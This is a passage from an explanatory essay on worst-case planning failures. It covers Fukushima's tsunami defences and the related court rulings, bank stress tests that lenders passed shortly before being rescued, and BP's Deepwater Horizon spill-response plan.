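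About 45 minutes later the tsunami destroyed the seawater pumps, which carried heat from the reactors to the sea and also cooled most of the generators. Eleven of the twelve generators then in service failed. Water ruined the batteries of units 1 and 2 and damaged the switchgear that workers might have used to connect power from elsewhere. The instruments went dead in the control room shared by units 1 and 2, and operators looked for replacement batteries in their own cars. The fuel in all three reactors melted over the next few days.

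Engineers install spare equipment because separate machines rarely break down together. If each of twelve generators had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance that at least eleven would fail would be less than one in a billion billion. That calculation doesn't apply when the generators depend on seaside pumps, because one flood can disable all the pumps at once.

Fukushima had two cliff edges. Water slightly above the 4-metre ground could reach the seawater pumps, and water above 10 metres could also reach the electrical equipment. The designers had put generators and batteries low in the buildings to protect them from earthquakes, which made the second cliff edge worse.

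The regulations had a similar gap. Under the official commentary on Japan's design guide, "long-term total loss of AC power supplies need not be considered", on the grounds that workers could restore the power lines or repair the generators. A long blackout was therefore beyond the design basis because of its type as well as its severity. Miyasaka, a former researcher at Japan's atomic energy institute, notes that a government working group pointed out in 1993 that France and the United States required protection against long blackouts. After Blayais, EDF extended the blackout in its scenarios from one day to three.

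Small improvements preserved emergency power at the Tokai-2 plant, about 100 miles to the south. Local officials had noticed that their tsunami map showed deeper flooding there than the plant's designers had assumed. The owner built a wall around the seawater pumps and began to seal the holes where pipes passed into the two pump pits. When the tsunami arrived, one pit was still unsealed, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators to the flood. The pumps in the sealed pit survived and kept the other two generators running.

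### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

A commission of Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade" in 2012. Acton and Hibbs agreed that it was preventable. They wrote only that TEPCO and the regulator "might" have predicted the scale of the tsunami with better methods, but they were more confident that the plant could have been protected, because European plants had already strengthened their defences after Blayais. They thought Japanese operators knew about this experience. Miyasaka found few mentions of Blayais in Japan's nuclear journals, so perhaps a few specialists knew about it and the rest of the profession did not.

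Engineers who stress the uncertainty have a good case about the earthquake. Seismologists had estimated a 99 per cent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within thirty years off Miyagi, where the 2011 earthquake began. That earthquake was magnitude 9.0 and released about 180 times as much energy as one of magnitude 7.5. TEPCO surveyed the coast for sand from the Jogan tsunami and found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. The researchers who had modelled that tsunami said they needed more surveys to settle its source. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016) explains that the science was young in 2002 and that the society's experts did not know such large tsunamis had occurred.

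The society nevertheless accepts that the design height was too low and that preparations for anything higher were insufficient, and it considers the lack of preparation at least as serious. Foreseeing what water above 10 metres would do to the generators did not require predicting a magnitude 9 earthquake. The 2008 calculation of 15.7 metres assumed a smaller earthquake than the one that occurred, so its closeness to the actual flood height was partly luck, but it was still the right warning for an engineer deciding where to put a generator.

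### The Japanese rulings

Japanese court rulings on the accident seem to conflict partly because the courts considered different questions. The main rulings are covered in *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, and for 2026 in Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

| Date | Court | Question | Ruling |
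|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Is the state liable to evacuees? | No |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Must former executives compensate TEPCO? | Yes, four must pay 13.3 trillion yen |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Were former executives criminally negligent? | No, acquittals final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Must former executives compensate TEPCO? | No, 2022 award overturned |
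| September 2026 | Osaka District Court | Are TEPCO and the state liable to 221 evacuees? | TEPCO must pay 103 of them about 90 million yen; the state is not liable |

The judges disagreed most sharply about the government's 2002 evaluation. The Tokyo District Court found it scientifically reliable and ruled that managers had a duty to act on it. In the criminal case, the Supreme Court held that it was not reliable enough for executives to predict such a tsunami, Newsday reported. The Tokyo High Court took a position in between. Its presiding judge said that TEPCO should have respected the evaluation, but that the evaluation was not a sufficient basis for building defences quickly, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

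Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders who brought the compensation case, replied that by this logic nobody could ever be liable, because tsunami prediction is still impossible. His clients planned to appeal, according to the news report carried by MarketBeat. Kawai's objection has some force, because managers who have to act only on firm predictions have little reason to act on uncertain ones, and predictions of rare floods are hardly ever firm.

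The cases against the state depended on whether regulation would have prevented the accident. The Osaka court followed the Supreme Court in finding that the accident might well have happened anyway. This finding is plausible if the regulator had demanded only a sea wall designed for the calculated tsunami, but less so if it had also demanded watertight rooms. One of the four Supreme Court judges dissented in 2022.

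None of these rulings settles the engineering question. A court decides whether particular people broke a legal duty, and in a criminal trial the prosecution must meet a high standard of proof. An engineer needs much less evidence to justify sealing a pump room.

### Building for a higher flood

The most direct fix since 2011 has been to raise the design basis. Within weeks of the accident, Chubu Electric Power began work on an 18-metre sea wall at its Hamaoka plant. Japan's parliament changed the law so that existing plants must meet new standards as knowledge improves. The 2013 standards cover volcanoes, tornadoes and tsunamis not caused by fault movement. European regulators carried out stress tests of nuclear plants in 2011 and 2012. For the French tests, ASN asked EDF to justify its design floods, including the historical data behind them, and to state whether they were adequate.

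A higher design basis still depends on a good estimate of the hazard. It will not help against a cause that is missing from the list of hazards, or a combination of events that experts wrongly judged to be unrelated. It also depends on honest data. In September 2026, two senior executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned amid a scandal over tampering with earthquake data (Hindustan Times, *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign*, 2026).

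Raising the design basis on paper can even hide a loss of safety margin. Before 2011, Japanese regulators increased the design earthquake for some plants, including Fukushima Daiichi, but required no building work where the plant already met it. Those plants were no stronger than before, and had less margin between their official limit and the point of failure. Acton and Hibbs warned that this could lead to cliff-edge effects.

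### Preparing for the loss of power and cooling

Engineers can also start from the harm and work backwards. ASN's *Specifications for the complementary safety assessment of nuclear installations* (2011), written for the French stress tests, lists flooding and earthquakes alongside loss of power and loss of cooling. An operator can study a loss of power or cooling without first deciding what caused it, which is useful because there are many possible causes, including some that nobody has thought of. In the European tests, operators had to assume that one defence after another failed, however unlikely this was, and work out how long staff would have before the fuel overheated.

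France then strengthened the emergency power supplies at its plants against extreme events that could affect every reactor on a site, according to *Concertation à l'occasion du 4ème réexamen* (2020), a record of a public consultation. Japan's 2013 standards also require measures for events beyond the design basis. The facilities these measures require can be slow to build. TEPCO has postponed an emergency facility for unit 7 of its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant until August 2029, nearly four years after the deadline.

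In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for all reactors on a site simultaneously losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. It made the requirements permanent in 2019. Under the industry's plan, FLEX, operators begin with installed equipment such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the plant, and later receive more from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix.

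Staff can make this repair without having predicted the cause, but the cause still affects whether it works. They have to reach the equipment, move it and find an intact place to connect it. Yu and Dejardin (2016), who studied similar equipment for a Belgian plant, found it especially useful when pipes burst and flood a building from inside, because more of the installed systems are then lost. But they defined it as equipment that staff can reach in a flood, so they assumed the hardest part was possible. At Fukushima, an explosion at unit 1 destroyed a cable and a hose that workers had laid to unit 2.

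Time may be even shorter than the planners expect. Fuel damage at Fukushima's unit 1 probably began two or three hours after the tsunami. At Blayais, outside help could not reach the plant until more than four hours after water began to cross the dyke. With a similar delay at unit 1, only people and equipment already on site could have made a difference.

TEPCO has now used both repairs at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where unit 6 returned to commercial operation in April 2026. In *Tsunami PRA and Its Protective Measures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant*, Souma, Imai and colleagues (2026) calculated that a tsunami would damage unit 7's reactor core about once in 4,800 years without sea walls, watertight doors and the new emergency equipment, and once in 10 million years with them.

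Employees of TEPCO and its software subsidiary wrote the paper, but it also includes less flattering results. More careful modelling of how water would run up the site and through openings in the walls more than doubled the calculated risk, to about once in 4 million years. No historical record can confirm a frequency that low. There is also still a cliff edge, though at a greater tsunami height. Once a tsunami exceeds about 17 metres, the reactor building becomes likely to flood, and nothing in the model would then prevent core damage.

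Damage to the sea wall was among the most important causes of the remaining risk, followed closely by watertight doors left open. Souma and colleagues suggest fitting the doors with buzzers.

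## What passing a stress test shows: banks that failed soon afterwards

Events sometimes show within months whether a bank stress test was right, whereas checking the TEPCO engineers' calculation would take 4 million years. Several large lenders have needed a government rescue soon after passing a stress test. Each of these passes covered much less than investors and politicians tended to assume, but critics who have called the tests worthless go too far.

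### The conditions attached to a pass

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus its debts, so it is the amount the bank can lose before it owes more than it owns. Supervisors express capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. With a starting percentage *k*, a calculated net loss *L* and a threshold *T*, a bank passes a stress test if

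*k* − *L*(*s*, *m*) ≥ *T*

where *s* is the scenario and *m* is the model that turns it into losses. Both *k* and *L* also depend on what the supervisor counts as capital. A pass therefore means that under this scenario, this loss model and this measure of capital, the bank stays above this threshold.

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion and capital of €8 billion, or 8 per cent, and needs 6 per cent to pass the stress test. In the scenario, a recession costs the bank €1.5 billion, which leaves it with 6.5 per cent, so it passes. The market value of its government bonds also falls by €1 billion. Because the bank intends to keep the bonds until the governments repay them, accounting rules let it ignore this fall, and the analysts leave it out. If they counted it, the bank would have 5.5 per cent and fail.

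Ignoring the fall in the bonds' value is reasonable only if the bank can keep them. If depositors ask for more than the bank has in cash, it must sell the bonds and record the loss, whatever accounting rule it uses. It may also run out of cash while its capital is still above the threshold. A capital test can miss this because it measures how much a bank can lose, rather than how many of its lenders it can repay at short notice.

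### Four passes

The table below lists four cases. The Irish percentages come from the financial news site interest.co.nz, and Dexia's come from FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*. Core Tier 1 is a stricter definition of high-quality capital than Tier 1.

| Institution | Test | Result | Threshold | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | US regulator's quarterly test, until 2008 | Above the requirement in all 24 quarters | Enough capital to survive the scenario | Government took control in September 2008 |
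| Bank of Ireland | European test, July 2010 | Fell from 9.2% to 7.1% | 6% Tier 1 | Awaiting a bailout in November 2010 |
| Allied Irish Banks | European test, July 2010 | Fell from 7.0% to 6.5% | 6% Tier 1 | Awaiting a bailout in November 2010 |
| Dexia | European test, July 2011 | Fell from 12.1% to 10.4% | 5% core Tier 1 | Government rescue in October 2011 |

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: an old model and a mild scenario

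Congress created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee them. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used a stress test to set how much capital they needed. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, examines how the test calculated losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages.

They found two faults. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market changed a great deal. It also prescribed a fall in house prices that was too mild. These errors multiply. If an outdated model predicts only half the defaults that a given fall in prices would cause, and the scenario is mild enough to halve them again, the calculated loss is a quarter of the true one.

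The regulator's test went wrong even on the 30-year fixed-rate mortgage, which is the most conventional American home loan and the product for which the regulator had the best data. Many accounts of the crisis emphasise exotic loans to people with poor credit instead.

### Ireland: capital that did not yet exist

In 2010, CEBS, a committee of European supervisors, coordinated a test of whether 91 banks could absorb losses on loans and investments, including government debt. Seven banks failed the test. Allied Irish Banks issued a statement on the day of the results, *AIB* (2010), welcoming the news that it had exceeded the threshold in every scenario.

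Allied Irish passed only on the basis that it would raise €7.4 billion, which the Irish regulator had already demanded after its own test, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut*. The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests* reported that the bank cleared the threshold by €352 million, so the capital it still had to raise was about twenty-one times its margin. Counting that capital in advance presumably also explains why the bank's ratio fell by only half a point in the test's severe recession.

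Irish officials applied their own loss rates to property loans, which made the test more demanding than the European organisers required. The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests* quotes the financial regulator, Matthew Elderfield, calling it "a severe stress level". Four months after passing, Bank of Ireland and AIB were waiting for money from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

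The loss estimates were too low. In March 2011 the Irish authorities concluded that four domestic banks needed another €24 billion, although part of that was an extra safety buffer. The banks had also become dependent on short-term loans, largely from central banks. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Measures Programme Report* describes two reviews in 2011, one to calculate how much capital the banks needed and another to set funding targets, so banks now had to satisfy the supervisor on funding as well as capital.

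### Dexia: the wrong measure

Dexia's pass is harder to explain by a mild scenario. The Franco-Belgian bank, which lent heavily to local governments, beat the 2011 pass mark by more than five percentage points, and only eight of the 90 banks ended with a higher capital ratio. Less than twelve weeks later, it was close to collapse. The test had therefore ranked the banks wrongly, as well as misjudging whether Dexia was safe.

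Critics focused on government debt. Investors feared that Greece and other euro-area countries would default, but the scenario did not include a default. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) explains that banks reduced the value of government bonds in their trading books, which hold assets for sale, and set aside larger provisions for the rest. Like the invented bank, they did not have to count the full fall in the market price of bonds they meant to keep. Andrea Enria, the authority's chairman, later told a parliamentary committee that the test had failed to reassure markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures" (City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*).

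Dexia might still have passed if the test had treated those bonds more harshly, since its ratio would have had to fall by another 5.4 percentage points to reach the threshold. The more direct cause of its collapse was a loss of funding. Dexia had relied heavily on short-term borrowing to finance long-term loans and bonds, and in the autumn of 2011 its lenders became unwilling to renew that borrowing, partly because of doubts about government bonds. Only a test that included a loss of funding would have measured this risk.

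The European Commission defended the test by saying that debt markets had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This defence is weak because the adverse scenario covered all of 2011 and 2012 and was meant to represent conditions worse than those of July.

The test's assumptions and method were also intended to restore confidence in the banks, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update*. A supervisor with that aim has a reason to avoid a scenario that many banks would fail, and a government default would have been such a scenario.

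### What a test would have shown at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test, although people often cite it alongside Dexia. The Fed tests the largest banks every year and generally tests those with assets of $100 billion to $250 billion every other year. Silicon Valley Bank had only recently grown into the second group, and its first test was due in 2024.

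The bank had bought long-dated bonds when interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds lost value because investors could buy new ones that paid more. At the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion in unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to keep and about $16 billion in shareholders' equity. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did.

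The bank would very probably have passed an earlier test. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the Fed modelled its severe scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, in which interest rates typically fell. Lower rates would have raised the price of the bank's bonds, so the scenario would have shown gains on the holdings that were its largest weakness.

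To expose the bank's losses, the analysts would have had to reverse the direction of interest rates and also change the measure of capital, because the capital rules let the bank leave out losses on bonds it planned to keep. A test with both changes would have shown a bank with almost no capital, even without modelling withdrawals. The bank's managers might then have sold shares or shorter-dated bonds while they still had time, although publishing such a result could also have started the run.

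The Fed's existing policy allowed it to add current risks to the usual recession scenario, so it could have included rising rates. The old US test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though flawed, had set a precedent by using one scenario in which rates rose sharply and another in which they fell.

### Early warning

Research on earlier tests suggests that these failures reflect a more general weakness. Alfaro and Drehmann (2009) found that few if any stress tests of national banking systems had identified serious vulnerabilities before the financial crisis of 2007–09. Most scenarios based on a country's own history were also milder than the crisis that followed. The IMF, which ran many of these tests, had carefully described the shortcomings of its models, but such warnings do little to offset a reassuring result.

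Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, concluded that macro stress tests are poorly suited to early warning but can be useful in managing a crisis. Early warning is difficult partly because banks look healthiest during a lending boom, when few borrowers default, house prices rise, and a model fitted to recent years projects small losses. Managers and supervisors also find it hard to take a severe scenario seriously during a boom. Once a crisis has begun, the main danger is obvious, and supervisors mostly need to know how much money each bank lacks.

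This evidence is biased, however, because a bank that passes and then collapses makes the news, while one that fails, raises capital and survives the next recession doesn't. Counting only collapses therefore makes the tests look worse than they are. This bias doesn't excuse the pre-2007 tests, because they found so little for anyone to fix, but it matters when judging tests that forced banks to act.

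### Tests as a way to recapitalise banks

The 2009 American test is the best evidence for this use. During the crisis, supervisors examined the nineteen largest US bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion or so. The Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not raise from investors. Most raised the money privately within months. The European test a year later found a total shortfall of only €3.5 billion.

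The American scenario was not especially accurate. Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, higher than the 8.9 per cent in the adverse scenario, while house prices fell much less than in the scenario. These errors hardly mattered, because the extra capital could absorb losses from any source.

It is harder to say how much of the recovery the test caused. The government had already put public money into the banks, and the economy began to grow again that summer. The Treasury's promise probably mattered as much as the calculation, since investors could believe a bad result without fearing that a collapse would follow. Federal Reserve staff report that the tested banks' main capital ratios have more than doubled since 2009 (Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*). But regulators also raised the minimum requirements in those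 years, so the tests can't be credited with the whole increase.

A capital shortage is also the problem this kind of test handles best. Extra capital makes lenders less likely to panic, but it would not have replaced the funding Dexia lost.

### Preparing for the test

Banks that know in advance how supervisors will test them may improve their results without becoming safer. They have a strong reason to try, because passing the annual test had become the tightest limit on capital for most large global banks, according to Anderson in *Stress Testing and Macroprudential Regulation*. Since 2020 the American test has also set part of each large bank's capital requirement. The bank must hold a buffer based on the fall in its capital ratio in the scenario plus a year of planned dividends. If the ratio falls from 12 to 9 per cent and the dividends amount to half a percentage point, the buffer is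 3.5 points.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models in full, including the equations and coefficients, and to invite comments each year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. It already had rules for setting unemployment and house prices in the scenario, and it proposed adding rules for seven more of the 28 variables, such as share prices and commercial property prices. The board approved the final version by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

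Michael Barr, who had earlier set out ten objections, cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. Suppose the invented bank moves €10 billion from loans that would lose 3 per cent in a recession to loans that would lose 5 per cent. The model correctly estimates the loss on the first kind but underestimates the loss on the second at 1 per cent. The bank's calculated loss falls from €1.5 billion to €1.3 billion, while its true loss rises to €1.7 billion. If other banks find the same error, they will buy the same assets, and one mistake in a model will become a weakness of the whole banking system.

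Barr also expected banks to make their balance sheets look safer around the test date and to buy temporary hedges. The proposed timetable would make some of this harder. The test would start from each bank's position on 30 September, and the Fed would publish the draft scenario around 15 October, too late for a bank to rearrange its loans in response. But banks would already know the models, and the new rules would give them a fair idea of the scenario. Banks with large trading businesses face a further obstacle because they will undergo two sets of market shocks each year and the Fed will use the worse result, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

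The Fed's staff conceded that disclosure could encourage banks to rely on the same models and delay improvements while risks build up. They argued that academics, analysts and the banks themselves would find errors, that banks could plan better, and that the public would have more confidence in the test's fairness. These benefits are real, especially when a secret calculation determines how much capital a company must hold by law. How much disclosure will increase gaming is unknown. Barr noted that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate the effect on capital.

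The closest precedent is the stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) emphasises that their regulator had disclosed the test completely. Outsiders could examine the model for years, yet the regulator did not update it. The paper attributes the test's failure to the old model and mild scenario rather than to gaming. This is only one case, but it supports Barr's warning that published models will become outdated more than his warning about banks exploiting them.

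An early sign of such a delay came in February 2026, when the Fed decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said this would let the Fed correct any deficiencies (Federal Reserve (2026)). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, replied that the requirements were already out of date and that changes to the models had made the test milder. He had calculated that three of the proposed models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The staff expected other changes to offset most of this.

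The biggest banks passed again in June 2026, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*. That result alone doesn't show that the banks are strong, because weak banks might also pass if the test were easy.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one test both to set capital requirements and to look for hidden weaknesses. A legal requirement should be predictable, but supervisors looking for weaknesses need the freedom to try something the banks have not prepared for. Barr has proposed separating the test from capital requirements, as Banking Dive reported. Supervisors could then examine a rise in interest rates or a sudden loss of deposits without changing every bank's buffer. But a bank could ignore a bad result unless the supervisor made it act, and most of the benefit of the 2009 test came from forcing banks to raise capital.

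## Worst-case figures and the ability to respond: Deepwater Horizon

Several of the banks passed because the scenario was too mild. The oil company BP, by contrast, had prepared on paper for a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico several times larger than the one it suffered there in 2010, yet it still took nearly three months to stop the oil.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion killed eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig finishing an exploratory well called Macondo about 50 miles off Louisiana. The rig sank two days later. Oil escaped from the wellhead on the seabed, 5,000 feet down, until BP capped it on 15 July. National Geographic (2011) reported an estimated total of 4.9 million barrels in 87 days, the worst offshore oil spill in American history.

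### How operators calculated the worst case

A worst-case discharge is the largest oil release that a US offshore operator must plan to respond to. For an exploratory well, it is the volume that would flow out in a day if nothing held the oil back. The Minerals Management Service (2006), which then regulated offshore drilling, required operators to consider reservoir pressure, pipe width, friction and other factors in their estimates, including the average daily flow over 30 days.

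The operator then had to describe which equipment would recover the oil "to the maximum extent practicable" in bad weather, who would supply it and how long it would take to arrive. It also had to show that it could handle the initial volume and then keep working, with enough storage, through a 30-day blowout. The Minerals Management Service asked for much less about stopping the leak. In *Regional and Subregional Oil Spill Response Plans* (2002), it told operators to "briefly describe" their general procedures for controlling the source of a spill.

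A company could cover all its facilities in the Gulf with one regional plan, and choose at least one worst case for each of several categories, such as exploratory drilling from mobile rigs. In most of the Gulf, its application for a new well could refer to that plan. This saved a lot of work, but it relied on one scenario to stand for many, as British pandemic planners did with influenza. The well with the greatest flow would need the most skimmers, the vessels and machines that collect oil from the surface, but it may not be the hardest to cap.

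### Planned and actual flow

In BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), the worst case for exploratory drilling was a blowout of 250,000 barrels a day at a site other than Macondo, 33 miles from shore. BP's *Initial Exploration Plan* (2009) for Macondo gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. BP certified that it could respond because this was lower than the 300,000 barrels a day in an earlier version of its regional plan.

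The official estimates in 2010 began far too low. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reported a leak of 5,000 barrels a day in the first weeks. The Environmental Defense Fund (2010) cited early June government estimates of 548,000 to 1.12 million barrels in total. The U.S. Coast Guard now describes a flow of 60,000 barrels a day for nearly 90 days. Hart Energy's *LLOG eyes Macondo block well* gives a court's figure of more than 3 million barrels.

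| Figure | Barrels a day |
|---|---|
| BP's regional plan, approved November 2008 | 300,000 |
| BP's regional plan, revised June 2009 | 250,000 |
| BP's exploration plan for Macondo, February 2009 | 162,000 |
| Official estimate, first weeks of the spill | 5,000 |
| Average implied by official totals, early June 2010 | About 12,000–24,000 |
| Average implied by 4.9 million barrels | About 56,000 |
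| Average implied by the court's figure | At least 34,000 |

BP's planned daily volume therefore exceeded the actual one. The figure for Macondo was nearly three times the highest average in the table, and the regional figure was more than four times that average. The plan had a separate scenario for exploratory drilling, and Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010), a post on a blog by law scholars, pointed out that this scenario's 250,000 barrels a day was more than the well was then thought to be releasing. Some critics thought BP had planned for too little, including the Environmental Defense Fund, which called it embarrassing that the worst case for sites more than ten miles offshore, a different scenario, was a total of 177,400 barrels.

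In April, while officials were talking about 5,000 barrels a day, the government had BP's worst-case estimate of 162,000 in its files. The presidential commission that investigated the spill suggested that public discussion of worst-case figures might have made the early response more urgent, according to Oil Change International's *Spill panel slams White House; warns over Arctic drilling*.

### Half a million barrels a day on paper

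To prepare for a blowout of 250,000 barrels a day, BP listed vessels that could supposedly recover 491,721 barrels a day. At that rate, they would have collected a full day's flow from Macondo in about three hours. Instead, the slick spread over thousands of square miles.

BP had already reduced the rate from the skimmers' nominal capacity, but adding up capacities still assumes that every skimmer is always surrounded by oil. Oil spreads into thin patches that skimmers have to find, and waves can carry it past the floating booms meant to contain it. A company can double its recovery rate on paper by listing twice as many skimmers, even if the extra ones would spend most of their time in clean water.

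Storage was a problem even on BP's own figures. The listed equipment could hold 299,066 barrels. BP expected 237,500 barrels of each day's discharge to remain on the water after evaporation and natural dispersal, so the tanks would fill in about 30 hours. BP also noted that a churned mixture of oil and seawater may be only 30 per cent oil. At that concentration, the tanks would have held the oil from about a day and a half of the actual spill. Barges could have emptied them, but BP would have needed to show that enough barges were available for weeks.

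The plan did not meet the 30-day requirement, because its response was designed for "an initial spill of 250,000 bbls", or one day's discharge at the plan's assumed rate. That is about a twentieth of what Macondo released. Thirty days at that rate would have come to 7.5 million barrels, more than the actual total. A plan that met the requirement would therefore have covered enough oil, but not enough time, since crews and equipment had to keep going for 87 days.

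### No tested way to stop the well

Most of BP's plan dealt with oil that had already reached the surface. To stop a blowout, a crew normally relies on the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well. If that fails, the operator can try to cap the well or drill a relief well, a second hole that meets the first deep underground so that workers can plug the original well.

BP wrote in its exploration plan that a blowout scenario was "not required" for Macondo, and that it did not have to discuss how it would respond to a spill there. It said it could afford to drill a relief well, but the main constraint was time, because drilling takes months. BP did not finally seal Macondo until 19 September, five months after the explosion.

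No diver can work at 5,000 feet, so engineers depended entirely on remotely operated vehicles. The National Incident Commander, who led the federal response, compared the problem to Apollo 13 rather than to the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Engineers tried containment domes and rubber plugs that nobody had tested at that depth. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) summarises the commission staff's view that industry and government were completely unprepared before the blowout, but that the work afterwards was impressive.

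Some people in the industry had foreseen the difficulty. Soraghan (2010), a reporter for the news service Greenwire, found a 2000 environmental assessment for a Shell deepwater operation, which warned that regaining control might require capping a well "at the seabed in great water depths". In the terms used for Hurricane Katrina, the gap had been mentioned ten years earlier but not closed.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

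BP's plans also contained mistakes that a careful reader would have caught. In its exploration plan, BP variously gave the distance from the well to the shore as less than ten miles, 48 miles, 49 miles and 190 miles. The inconsistency mattered because BP relied on the 48-mile figure when it concluded that a spill would do no significant harm to beaches and wetlands.

Other companies made the same mistakes. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, lawmakers criticised the Gulf plans of five oil companies. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, three of the plans gave a telephone number for a marine scientist who had died in 2005, and four discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. All five companies had told the government that they could handle spills much larger than Macondo, and the regulator had approved every plan.

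The plans were alike partly because companies used the same contractor, The Response Group. It produced both BP's plan and ExxonMobil's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009), which open with nearly the same sentences. Standard text is harmless in a section on how to measure an oil slick, but in a section on local wildlife it suggests that nobody had thought about the place the plan was for. HeraldNet's *BP's spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows* reports that the phone numbers BP listed for marine mammal rescue offices in Louisiana and Florida no longer worked.

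The mention of walruses did not make the spill worse, but it is good evidence of how carefully officials reviewed the plan. If they missed an animal that does not live in the Gulf of Mexico, they probably did not check whether the skimmers could recover half a million barrels a day.

Yet the approved plan complied with government standards for a worst-case discharge, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review (ISPR)* (2011). An operator could meet those standards by listing enough equipment. In the certificate, it promised only what was "practicable", so a company with no good way to cap a deep well could sign honestly. The review team also found that the government's local contingency plans in the Gulf left out worst-case discharges from offshore wells, an omission it called unacceptable, and that some sections still read "To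 Be Developed" after more than a decade.

### A sunken rig in the 2002 exercise

The Coast Guard and other agencies held national spill exercises in 2002, 2004, 2007 and March 2010. The 2002 exercise came closest to the disaster, as its scenarios included an oil leak from a sunken rig in the Gulf of Mexico.

*Lessons Learned from 2002 Spill of National Significance (SONS) Exercise* (Zukowski, Brolin and colleagues, 2003) describes an exercise that federal and state agencies, ExxonMobil and a shipping company planned for almost two years. Officials in the affected ports first discussed what they would do. From 23 to 25 April 2002, participants in New Orleans worked through the decisions of a national incident commander, the person who would lead the federal response. A seminar for senior officials and executives followed in Washington. All of these events were discussions, mainly about who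 would be in charge.

The exercise nevertheless exposed weaknesses in equipment. The after-action report found too few aircraft to spray dispersants, the chemicals that break up oil, and an unclear process for getting help from the military. It also warned that companies would not adequately develop new response technology unless the government required them to use it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Offshore drilling disaster* adds that government budget rules and regulations had held back research, partly by confining some tests to small tanks. In 2010 responders had to wait for hurried tests of whether dispersants were safe to use a mile underwater.

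The Coast Guard made some progress on command. The 2004 exercise found the same confusion about the incident commander's role, but by March 2010 the Coast Guard had defined and tested the role. Lieutenant Kelly Dietrich, who helped coordinate that exercise, told the Center for Public Integrity that it made the real response much smoother. She had an interest in saying so, and the government still took eleven days to name a commander, Admiral Thad Allen, who had played the same role in 2002.

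The warning about technology went unheeded, like most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. The lesson about command probably made progress because the Coast Guard could define a command role itself, whereas forcing oil companies to develop new equipment at their own expense needed a rule.

Later exercises also moved away from the scenario that had revealed the problem. In the 2007 exercise, an earthquake and a tornado damaged fuel stores along the Mississippi. In March 2010, less than four weeks before the blowout, participants responded to a simulated tanker leak of 18 million gallons, about 430,000 barrels, off Maine. A tanker can lose only the oil it carries, so responders don't need to stop oil flowing from an underground reservoir. Terry Garcia, a member of the presidential commission, told National Geographic that industry had made tankers safer after the *Exxon Valdez* but was "like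 an army always preparing for the last war".

### Whether the blowout was too unlikely to prepare for

BP defended itself by saying it had no reason to expect such an accident. In its exploration plan, it repeatedly called an accidental spill "unlikely". Asked later about such statements, the BP executive Lamar McKay said "we weren't expecting this" when the company submitted the plan.

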